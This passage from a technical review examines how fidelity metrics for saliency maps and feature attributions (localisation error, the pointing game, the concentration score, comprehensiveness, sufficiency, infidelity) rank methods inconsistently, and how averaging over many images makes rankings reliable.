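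They therefore rescaled each AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any removal order could produce for that model and text. Checking every order is feasible only for very short texts, so they developed an approximate search. The rescaling changed the ranking of models considerably but largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods. On a single input, rescaling cannot change the methods' order because every method's score is rescaled with the same formula, but it can change their averages across inputs by giving some inputs more weight.

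*Saliency-R1* uses the outputs for the original and blank images as the two ends of its scale. This is again a problem when the model is confident about the blank image, because the two outputs may then be close together. Dividing by a small difference turns small changes into large ones.

### Unequal information loss in language models

Deletion at least removes the same number of pixels for every method, even if those pixels contain different amounts of information. Some metrics for language models don't remove the same number of words for every method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a metric that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then checks how well the model's output is preserved. Under this metric, methods with higher average scores keep more words.

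On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient method, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients kept 18 to 21. The random scores also did better than all three, with a result of 0.132 against 0.087 to 0.089. When Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, the random scores came last.

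## Are localisation and concentration scores any steadier?

Localisation error, the pointing game and the concentration score don't require choosing a replacement value. The first two leave the picture intact and compare the saliency map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. The concentration score crops the picture and enlarges the crop, so there is no removed area to fill. But turning a map into a box, a point or a crop requires other choices that can also change the ranking.

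### Boxes, points and crops

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) calculated localisation error by producing a map for each image's labelled class and drawing the tightest box around the pixels that scored above 0.5. The map counted as an error unless this box and a labelled box had an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) above 0.5. Localisation error is the percentage of images with an error, so lower is better.

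Suppose a map marks a 36 by 36 square in the middle of a 40 by 40 object box. The overlap is 1,296/1,600, or 0.81, which counts as a success. If the map also marks one stray pixel below and to the right of the object, the tight box could stretch to 80 by 80. The stretched box shares an area of 38 by 38 with the object box, and together they cover 6,400 + 1,600 − 1,444 = 6,556 pixels. The overlap falls to 0.22, which counts as an error.

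Some researchers avoid this by drawing the box around only the largest connected group of marked pixels, as Choe, Oh and colleagues did at first in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). That would restore the overlap of 0.81. But if a cat stood behind a tree and the map marked its head on one side and its tail on the other, the box would leave one of them out.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object, and a higher share of hits is better. *CAMERAS* (2021) points out that this ignores how precise the rest of the map is. Even this simple test can require extra decisions, because some attribution methods produce maps of only ones and zeros, which have no single highest pixel. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) presents such a method and gets around the problem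 by adding up four maps of different sizes and blurring the total. It used different sizes for the two test datasets because one had smaller objects.

Dabkowski and Gal introduced the concentration score. The evaluator cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, stretches it to the classifier's input size and runs the classifier on it. The score is

$$s=\log(\max(a,0.05))-\log(p),$$

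where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class on the crop. Low is good. The lower limit of 0.05 on the area means that the score cannot fall below about −3.0, but it has no upper limit.

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the stretched box from the earlier example has $a = 0.13$. If the classifier gives the crop a probability of 0.9, the score is −1.9. At the same probability, the score without the stray pixel would have been −2.9, so the pixel worsens it by only 1.0. But if the crop leaves out something essential and the probability falls to 0.000001, the score is +11.8.

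A few such images can dominate an average. Suppose method A scores −1.9 on nine images and +11.8 on the tenth, averaging −0.53. Method B marks half of every image and gets a probability of 0.9 each time, so it always scores about −0.59. Method B has the better (lower) average, although method A scores better on nine of the ten images.

### The 2017 results

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network, called a masking model, to produce a saliency map in a single pass. They compared it with earlier methods and simple boxes on ImageNet, using the GoogLeNet classifier.

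| Map or box | Localisation error (%) | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Central box covering half the picture | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Box around the whole picture | 59.7 | 1.366 |

(Excitation backprop traces the class score backwards through the network.)

The two metrics ranked all six rows in the same order, agreeing better than most pairs of removal metrics do. But the simple boxes did surprisingly well. A box around the whole picture succeeded on 40% of images, because many ImageNet objects fill more than half the frame. The central box beat two published methods: class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), which had an error rate of 48.1%, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had an error rate of 57.8%.

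The concentration score was also likely to favour the masking model. The model was trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the class probability on the preserved region, with a penalty on the region's size, and the score combines nearly the same two quantities. Dabkowski and Gal published only averages, so it is unclear how much a few images with tiny probabilities influenced them. All the averages are positive, even the one for labelled boxes, whereas a small, well-recognised crop scores around −2. This is partly because GoogLeNet gives some complete pictures a low probability for the labelled class.

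### How the threshold picks a winner

The choice of threshold can change which of two maps succeeds at localisation and which fails. For example, two maps might highlight a dog whose true box measures 40 by 40. In map A, the face, an area of 20 by 20, scores 1.0 and the rest of the dog scores 0.3. In map B, the whole dog scores 1.0 and a margin around it scores 0.3, so the marked area measures 60 by 60. At a threshold of 0.5, map A's box covers only the face and has an overlap of 0.25, while map B's box matches the true box exactly. At 0.2, map A's box matches exactly and map B's has an overlap of 0.44.

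In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) tested three rules for choosing which pixels of a saliency map to keep, using about 50,000 ImageNet images. The value rule rescales the map to between 0 and 1 and keeps pixels above a fixed level. The energy rule keeps the highest-scoring pixels until they hold a chosen share of the map's total score. The mean rule keeps pixels that score above a chosen multiple of the map's average. They tuned the threshold for every method and rule on separate images. The table gives the localisation errors in per cent, with ranks in brackets.

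| Attribution method | Value rule | Energy rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 (1) | 43.1 (2) | 43.2 (4) |
| Gradient | 46.0 (2) | 43.9 (3) | 41.7 (2) |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 (3) | 38.7 (1) | 39.0 (1) |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 (4) | 48.0 (5) | 47.5 (5) |
| Guided Backprop | 50.2 (5) | 47.0 (4) | 42.0 (3) |
| Occlusion | 51.2 (6) | 49.4 (6) | 48.6 (6) |

The learned mask is their own method, which searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, makes the class probability collapse. It ranks first under the value rule and fourth under the mean rule. With 50,000 pictures, the standard error of each figure is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain changes of several points. This is the same kind of bias as the one from replacement values.

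The rule also affects whether a method looks useful. Dabkowski and Gal took their figures for the gradient method and excitation backprop from the mean rule. Both methods clearly beat the central box under that rule but are almost level with it under the value rule.

The best level for the value rule ranged from 0.05 for Guided Backprop to 0.30 for Grad-CAM and occlusion, so using a single level for all methods would have favoured some of them. Choe and colleagues found that this had distorted several years of research on weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels must also locate the object. The best reported success rate had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

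Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three datasets. They gave every method the same amount of labelled data for choosing its settings and replaced the fixed threshold with measures that don't depend on one, such as the success rate at each method's own best threshold. CAM averaged 63.8 out of 100, and the later methods' averages ranged from 1.1 points below that to 0.2 points above. Several of the later methods spread the map from the most distinctive part, such as a duck's face, over the rest of the body. At a fixed threshold, this enlarged the box but did not necessarily help the map separate the duck from the background.

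Finding each method's best threshold requires labelled boxes, which users often don't have. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance dropped significantly when models were chosen using only class labels and thresholds using only the image. Another option is to calculate the overlap at every threshold and take the area under the resulting curve. Aksoy did this for seven methods on skin lesion images in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), after finding that different single thresholds gave contradictory results.

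### Boxes or outlines

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a box is a crude summary of a map. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*Rethinking Localization Map*, 2020) drew exact outlines of the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and compared five methods, all of which Choe and colleagues had also tested. CutMix came third and CAM last by box accuracy, but they swapped places when the methods were ranked by overlap with the outlines. The two rankings agree on the order of six of the ten pairs of methods, when five would be expected by chance.

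Zhang and colleagues show that a map can be noisy or miss important parts of the object and still yield an accurate box if its outermost pixels are in the right places. A map can also mark the main part of the object correctly but get no credit because its box is too small.

The pointing game, by contrast, can be too easy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested up to 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The box around the object covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random pixel usually scored a hit. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so they were hard to tell apart.

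Scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with often small objects, where the centre of the picture was a hit only 28% of the time. Occlusion had the most hits of the six methods in the table above, but the worst localisation error under all three threshold rules. The change of dataset may explain some of that reversal, but occlusion could also be good at finding one point on an object and bad at covering the rest.

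The rankings also depend on the network. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.98, but came last on EfficientViT-B2, a vision transformer, with 0.55, which is worse than a random pixel. The rankings from pairs of networks had an average correlation of only 0.35.

Nishankar and colleagues also calculated what share of a map's total score fell inside the exact outline of the object. Where Grad-CAM had scored a perfect 1.00 on the pointing game, only 0.51 to 0.60 of its total score lay inside the outline. They conclude that Grad-CAM's lead was largely an artefact of using boxes, but their tables only partly support this. Using outlines shrank some of its leads, yet Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first on the same five networks under both measures.

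### Do images agree on the ranking?

No published study appears to have measured Krippendorff's alpha for localisation error or the concentration score, so it is unknown whether either metric ranks attribution methods consistently from image to image.

Average scores cannot show whether two methods keep the same ranking from image to image. In the 2017 results, the masking model had an error of 36.9% and the gradient method 41.7%. If their successes were independent, the masking model alone would succeed on 26% of images and the gradient method alone on 22%, with a tie on the rest. The ranking on one image would then be nearly useless for predicting the ranking on the next. But the averages would be the same if the masking model succeeded on every image where the gradient method did, plus another 5% of images, and then the ranking would never reverse.

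Fresz and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They joined four pictures into a two-by-two mosaic, with two pictures showing the target class and two showing other classes. Their main metric, precision, is the share of a map's positive scores that falls on the two target pictures. If a map for "tabby cat" places totals of 30 and 40 on the two cats and 20 and 10 on two sports cars, its precision is 0.70. Scores spread at random would give about 0.50.

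With a mosaic, researchers partly know the right location because they chose where to put each picture. The same is true of the metric based on pasted patterns, which had the highest alpha in the comparison by Gevaert and colleagues. A mosaic also requires a weaker assumption than a box does. It assumes that evidence for "cat" lies mostly in the pictures of cats, but not necessarily on the cat itself, so marking the sofa under the cat doesn't lower a map's score.

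Fresz and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on two networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller VGG11. The alpha values for precision were:

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The values for ResNet-50 on the first two sets are well above the highest value in the 2020 test, 0.48. If only two methods were compared, an alpha of 0.71 would mean the better one won on 92% of mosaics. However, the two studies used different methods, networks and pictures, and alpha depends on all of them. When Fresz and colleagues kept only the four methods that can give negative scores, alpha for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet mosaics fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

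The low values for the dogs may come from the network rather than the metric. If a network can hardly tell the two breeds apart, the same features count as evidence for both, and an accurate map would spread its scores over all four pictures. Small accidental differences would then decide the ranking. Something similar may explain the lower values for VGG11, which put the target class first on only 35% of the ImageNet mosaics, compared with 63% for ResNet-50.

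A ranking of methods that was consistent across images could also change between networks. LIME had the best average precision with ResNet-50 but only the fifth best with VGG11. And a method's success on one mosaic was a poor guide to how other methods did on it. On the cats and cars, most correlations between methods were close to zero, even though alpha was 0.88 for ResNet-50, which meant that the methods kept nearly the same order from mosaic to mosaic.

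### Why a steady score can still be wrong

The mosaic results also show that a metric can be very consistent while measuring the wrong thing. For the four methods that can give negative scores, Fresz and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, which compares the positive scores on the target pictures with both the positive and negative scores on those pictures. On the mosaics of similar dogs with ResNet-50, alpha was 0.98 for sensitivity but only 0.24 for precision.

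This is probably because each method has its own typical balance of positive and negative scores. B-cos, a method that needs a specially built network, gives hardly any negative scores, so its sensitivity is close to 1 no matter where its positive scores fall. Integrated Gradients gives positive and negative scores in roughly equal amounts, so its sensitivity stays near 0.5. The signs of the scores, rather than the maps' success in finding the right dog, keep the ranking almost the same on every mosaic.

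The coarseness of a method's maps may similarly keep localisation metrics steady. Grad-CAM enlarges a grid that can be as small as 7 by 7, which tends to produce smooth patches instead of isolated pixels. These patches fit a bounding box well, whatever the network relied on. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared attribution methods on three remote sensing datasets with two localisation metrics, and Grad-CAM scored best in five of the six comparisons. This could mean that Grad-CAM is the most accurate method, or only that coarse maps match labelled regions better.

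A map that contains no information about the classifier can have the best localisation score. Choe and colleagues trained a separate network to find objects directly, using five or ten labelled pictures per class. It averaged 75.7 out of 100, against 63.8 for CAM, and reached 92.0 on the bird photographs. Its maps cannot explain the classifier's decisions, because it was trained independently of the classifier.

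Conversely, a map that shows exactly how strongly each part of a picture indicates the class can fail, as when the map of a car correctly highlights the road. Choe and colleagues proved that a threshold can separate the object from the background in such a map only when every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. Photographs of ducks often show water but less often show the duck's feet, so water is better evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

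Fong and Vedaldi found a real example in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", where their map highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Manually covering the spoon lowered the class probability more than covering the jar did, apparently because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. This map would have counted as an error if it had been scored against a box around the jar.

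Even a classifier that relies only on the object may not use all of it. Across 76 classes of animals, Fong and Vedaldi's maps gave more weight to eyes than to feet. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face, and the face fills a quarter of the dog's box, an accurate map has an overlap of 0.25 and counts as an error. The pointing game would count the same map as a hit, but it would still penalise an accurate map for highlighting evidence outside the box, such as the spoon.

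The concentration score avoids some of these problems because it depends on how the classifier responds to the crop. If the classifier needs the water to recognise the duck, a crop without water gets a bad score. But when the evidence is in two separate places, a rectangle that covers both must also include everything in between. Cropping also makes objects larger, which can help the classifier regardless of the map. In the 2017 results, the central box had a concentration score of 0.645. Subtracting the area term, $\log 0.5 = -0.693$, leaves an average $-\log p$ of 1.338, compared with 1.366 for the whole picture. On this measure, GoogLeNet was therefore slightly more confident about the central crop, which can be made without a saliency map.

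### Do these scores predict whether a map helps people?

A saliency metric that measures fidelity poorly could still be worth using if it predicted how much a map helps someone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 online participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw pictures with ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, the 2019 method that produces maps of ones and zeros.

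For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues took 150 pictures that the network had classified correctly and correlated the maps' scores with the participants' accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for overlap, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for success at localisation. Even the largest accounts for less than 5% of the variance in accuracy. For extremal perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. With 150 pictures, values that small are hard to distinguish from zero.

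The true relationship could be somewhat stronger. Some combinations of picture and map had only two participants, so the measured accuracy for a single picture is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The analysis also included only pictures with correct labels, so it could not test whether well-placed maps help people notice mistakes.

Other results from the study suggest that participants did not need help finding the object. One group saw heatmaps from a program that detects the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On ImageNet, including pictures altered to fool the network, this group judged 72.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM, 73.9% for extremal perturbation and 72.4% for participants who saw only the classifier's confidence. The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. A group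 that saw three similar training pictures instead of a heatmap did best, at 76.1%. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the predicted label was right or wrong.

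## Do metrics disagree because they are faulty or because they ask different questions?

When two fidelity metrics disagree about the same saliency maps, at least one of them may be measuring fidelity badly. Or the word "fidelity" may be too vague to pick out a single quantity, so that each metric measures something different that could reasonably be called fidelity.

The low correlations between metrics in the 2020 test and later studies could mean either that some metrics are faulty or that the metrics measure different things. If some are faulty, researchers should find the best one and drop the rest. But testing can't identify a best metric if they measure different things, so researchers would have to decide what they want to know.

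### Two ears and a tail

Metrics can disagree without being faulty when the evidence in a picture is redundant. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog from its two ears and its tail, each in a separate patch of the picture. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 if at least one ear is visible, plus 0.1 if the tail is visible. The probability is 0.9 for the intact picture and stays at 0.9 when one ear is hidden.

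Occlusion and the Shapley value produce different maps here, and both are calculated correctly. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, gives each ear a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each ear 0.4, because each ear comes before the other in half of the orders in which the patches could be added, and it adds 0.8 when it does. Both methods give the tail 0.1.

Three metrics can compare them:

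- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in output when the evaluator removes the top-ranked patches. High is good.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in output when the evaluator keeps only those patches. Low is good, despite the name.
- **Infidelity** compares the fall in output after each alteration with the fall that the map's scores predict, and averages the squared errors. Low is good.

| Metric | Good when | Shapley map | Occlusion map | Better map |
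|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, top patch | low | 0.1 | 0.8 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top patch | high | 0 | 0.1 | Occlusion |
| Sufficiency, top two patches | low | 0.1 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, top two patches | high | 0.8 | 0.1 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, one patch at a time | low | 0.107 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, all seven groups of patches | low | 0.091 | 0.183 | Shapley |

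With one patch, the evaluator tests an ear for the Shapley map and the tail for the occlusion map. An ear alone keeps the probability at 0.8, but removing it doesn't lower the probability because the other ear is still there. With two patches, the evaluator tests both ears for the Shapley map, and the tail and one ear for the occlusion map, which reverses both results. Each map scores better in three of the six comparisons, even though the example contains no noise or arbitrary responses to unnatural images.

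### Necessity and sufficiency

Either ear is sufficient for a probability of 0.8, but neither is necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that philosophers have long studied this distinction. In probabilistic terms, the sufficiency of $x$ for $y$ is $P(y\mid x)$ and its necessity is $P(x\mid y)$. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures "dog", including all 40 that show a collar. The collar then has a sufficiency of 40/40 = 1 and a necessity of 40/100 = 0.4.

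*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces the same distinction to early work on saliency maps by Dabkowski and Gal, who separated the smallest region that is enough for the classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents it. In the dog example, the first region is one ear and the second is both ears.

Which metric matters depends on the user. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because changing any feature on it should change the decision. The scientist can discard false positives but does not want the explanation to miss a real interaction.

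### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues develop the case for different questions most fully. They write the fidelity of an explanation $e$ for an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,[\ell(\omega;s)],$$

where $s$ is the model's output. The formula separates three choices:

- The comparisons, $\nu$, are the altered inputs that the evaluator tests. They depend on which features the evaluator alters, how many, and what replaces them.
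- The assessment, $\ell$, determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in output.
- The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the assessments into one number, usually an average or a correlation.

They rewrote eight metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and aggregation but make different comparisons. Comprehensiveness removes one set of features, while AOPC removes a series of growing sets. Infidelity and the group version of faithfulness correlation both compare scores with changes in output, but infidelity penalises scores of the wrong size, whereas a correlation does not depend on their scale. The formula does not cover metrics that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

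Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if, for at least one model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They proved that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent. The proof uses the four-pixel model and maps A and B from the earlier deletion example, plus a third map, C, which scores the pixels 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15. The evaluator removes or keeps each map's top two pixels, and calculates infidelity one pixel at a time.

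| Map | Top two pixels | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each metric ranks a different map first. Map A's scores exactly match the effects of removing single pixels, keeping only map B's top pixels preserves the most output, and removing map C's top pixels lowers the output most. The model is also ordinary, since restoring a pixel never lowers its output.

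The proof requires only one reversed ranking per pair of metrics, so it doesn't show how often these metrics disagree on real images. It also doesn't show whether they disagree because they are faulty or because they measure different things, since two poor measures of the same quantity would sometimes produce reversed rankings too.

### Is fidelity one concept?

Shanklin and colleagues therefore give separate arguments that fidelity is a single but incomplete concept. One is that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a saliency map does not come with one. A reader could take the map as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of pixels, or a selection of the pixels that matter. Even a selection could mean either that the model needs those pixels or that they are enough. Asking for an accurate explanation does not specify which reading to use, so the choice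 has to be based on the map's intended use.

They also argue that the disagreement is not measurement error, because their formula reproduces each metric's ranking exactly and the metrics therefore define different quantities. This argument is weaker, because two metrics with different formulas can still be meant to measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one may measure the resistance of a wire, but both are meant to measure temperature, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

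One test is whether metrics disagree in cases where they should agree. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the top pixels are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those pixels are kept. If pixels contribute to the output independently, as in a linear model, the first fall is the sum of the top pixels' contributions and the second is the sum of all the others, so the two always add up to the same total. With the same replacement value and number of pixels, the map with the larger first fall must therefore have the smaller second fall, which makes it better on both metrics. The two metrics can disagree only if pixels interact, for example because they are redundant or work only together. Real networks have many such interactions, so differences in what the metrics measure could well explain why some attribution methods consistently do better on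 one kind of metric than on another.

Differences in these three choices cannot explain why a single metric ranks methods differently from image to image, because the evaluator makes the same choices for every image. The cause must be noise, arbitrary responses to altered images, or real differences between the images. For example, if only one of the dog's ears is visible, there is no redundancy, and the occlusion and Shapley maps are identical.

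Replacement values are harder to classify. Replacing pixels with black can test something different from replacing them with the dataset mean, and both questions can be meaningful, as in the linear example with a bright pixel. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a difference is part of the question or an error in measuring the answer. But someone who uses black only because it is the software's default has not decided to compare the picture with a black one. If we treated every change of setting as a new question, we could never count an inconsistency against a metric.

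### Metrics that fail at their own task

Some metrics give results that are wrong for any reasonable question. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested metrics on explanations whose quality they controlled. They used tabular data instead of images and a logistic regression, a simple model whose correct explanations they could calculate. They then gave a growing share of the inputs the wrong explanations by shuffling the explanations among them.

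Scores should have worsened steadily on all three metrics, but they did so on only one, the area under an ablation curve, which is similar to deletion. Scores on the second metric, which compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations, barely changed until half the inputs were affected. The third, PGI, measures how much the output changes when the evaluator adds noise to the top-ranked features. Its scores did not consistently follow the decline in quality.

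PGI rankings also depended on how many features the evaluator altered. On spam e-mail data, one set of explanations ranked first with up to 11 altered features, another with 12 to 41, and a third with more than 41. Barr and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical basis for choosing this number. They still think the right metric may depend on the context, so they can present evidence of faulty metrics without assuming a single concept of fidelity.

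*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes scoring metrics by "diagnosticity", the probability that a metric ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ is more faithful. Calculating this requires pairs whose correct order is known, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. This test is fair even if fidelity has several meanings, because random explanations should do badly on average under all of them. But if two metrics both rank real explanations above random ones and disagree about the order of the real ones, the test cannot show which metric is right.

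A metric can also fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about points joined by links. They call an explanation strictly necessary if every change to the part it marks changes the output, so an explanation full of irrelevant links should score badly. However, several popular necessity metrics delete everything the explanation marks. If only one link matters, an explanation that marks only that link gets the same score as one that marks the whole graph.

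Deleting a random share of the marked links doesn't solve this, because a relevant link is just as likely to be deleted however many irrelevant ones the explanation includes. In one experiment, explanations covering the top 30% of links scored 18 on such a metric, and those covering the top 90% scored 21. When Azzolin and colleagues deleted a fixed number of links instead, the scores became 54 and 34, which penalised the larger explanations as intended.

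The same problem affects comprehensiveness, which Subhash and colleagues classify as a check for false positives. Marking irrelevant pixels can lower the score only when every map must mark the same number of pixels, because each irrelevant pixel then takes the place of a relevant one.

### What a purpose settles: reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues use US credit refusals to show how a purpose can narrow the choice of metric. The law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

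In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in a notice. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among groups of related factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular form of faithfulness correlation. This let them ask which parts of that metric are justified by the purpose of the notice.

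The notice's purpose helps in choosing the reference profile, which plays the same role as the replacement value for an image. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and help the applicant see where they fell short. Both aims are reasons to use a reference profile that only just qualifies. Nair and colleagues allow this, but their illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. The official interpretation only partly supports using a profile that only just qualifies, because one of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but another uses the average of all applicants.

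The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

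Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem gets any weight. The dog's two ears present the same difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that works for both cases.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) likewise finds that the Shapley rule does not determine the reference or how factors are grouped. The shares can add up exactly to the difference in score even if the reference is a poor choice. If a group of credit card factors gets a large share, a reader can't tell from that share whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

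### Choosing the metric that favours a method

Accepting several meanings of fidelity makes cherry-picking easier. In the dog example, the inventor of either map could publish only the three comparisons in which that map scores better, and every number would be correct. If five attribution methods are equally good and each metric is equally likely to rank any of them first, an author who tries ten independent metrics has an 89% chance of finding at least one that ranks a favoured method first. Real metrics are not fully independent, which lowers that chance, but most have several settings to try, which raises it.

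When Wickstrøm and colleagues chose settings to suit layer-wise relevance propagation alone, its deletion score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86 (lower is better). Scores from different settings are not comparable, but an author who compared this 7.86 with the gradient method's 20.23 under the standard settings would make layer-wise relevance propagation look much better than the gradient method.

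Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue that banks and others who certify explanations as faithful must disclose the settings they used. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Both practices make cherry-picking easier to detect, but readers also need a stated purpose to decide which result to act on. Authors should state that purpose before they see the scores, because it is easy to think of one that suits a metric they have already chosen.

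## If images disagree, can a ranking by average score still be trusted?

Tomsett and colleagues concluded from their low alpha values that dataset-level scores are an unreliable guide to how attribution methods will do on future test images. Gomez and Mouchère went further and wrote that the metrics give no insight into the methods at all. Whether they are right depends on what someone wants to infer when method A has the best average score. It could be any of three claims:

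1. A would also have the best average on new images from the same source.
2. A gives the best map for one particular image.
3. A would still have the best average if the evaluator had implemented the metric differently, for example by replacing removed pixels with blur instead of black.

An opinion poll raises the same three issues. If 55% of voters prefer candidate A, a poll of 10,000 random voters will almost certainly put A first. But a guess that a particular voter prefers A will still be wrong 45% of the time. And if the question was worded to favour A, polling more voters will not remove the bias.

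A low alpha is direct evidence against the second claim. It doesn't necessarily undermine the first, and it doesn't directly affect the third, because the evaluator used the same implementation for every image.

### How averaging makes a ranking reliable

Psychologists who average the ratings of several judges use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how reliable the average is. The formula follows from the meaning of alpha. With many images, alpha is the share of the variance in ranks that goes with the choice of method, and the other $1-\alpha$ is variation from image to image. Averaging each method's ranks over $N$ images leaves the first part as it was and divides the second by $N$. The reliability of the average ranks is therefore

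$$R_N=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)/N}=\frac{N\alpha}{1+(N-1)\alpha}.$$

$R_N$ is the expected correlation between the average ranks from two separate sets of $N$ images. The table applies the formula to three alpha values from the 2020 test, all without the edge detector. These reliabilities are calculated from published figures, and nobody has measured them directly.

| Metric | Alpha | 10 images | 100 images | 10,000 images |
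|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$, mean replacement | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels, random colours | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels, mean replacement | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

An alpha of 0.13 is very low. With only two methods, it would mean that the better one beat the other on just 68% of images. Yet the ranking averaged over 100 images has a reliability of about 0.94, and the ranking averaged over all 10,000 test images is almost perfectly repeatable. Even $F$, which had the lowest alpha in the test, gives a repeatable average ranking with 10,000 images.

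The calculation assumes that all images, including new ones, are independent draws from the same source, and that the network, attribution methods and metric stay the same. The formula applies to rankings by average rank, but most papers rank by average score, and a few extreme scores can make the two rankings differ. It was derived for a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, but the two statistics are nearly equal when there are many images and each has a complete ranking of the methods without ties.

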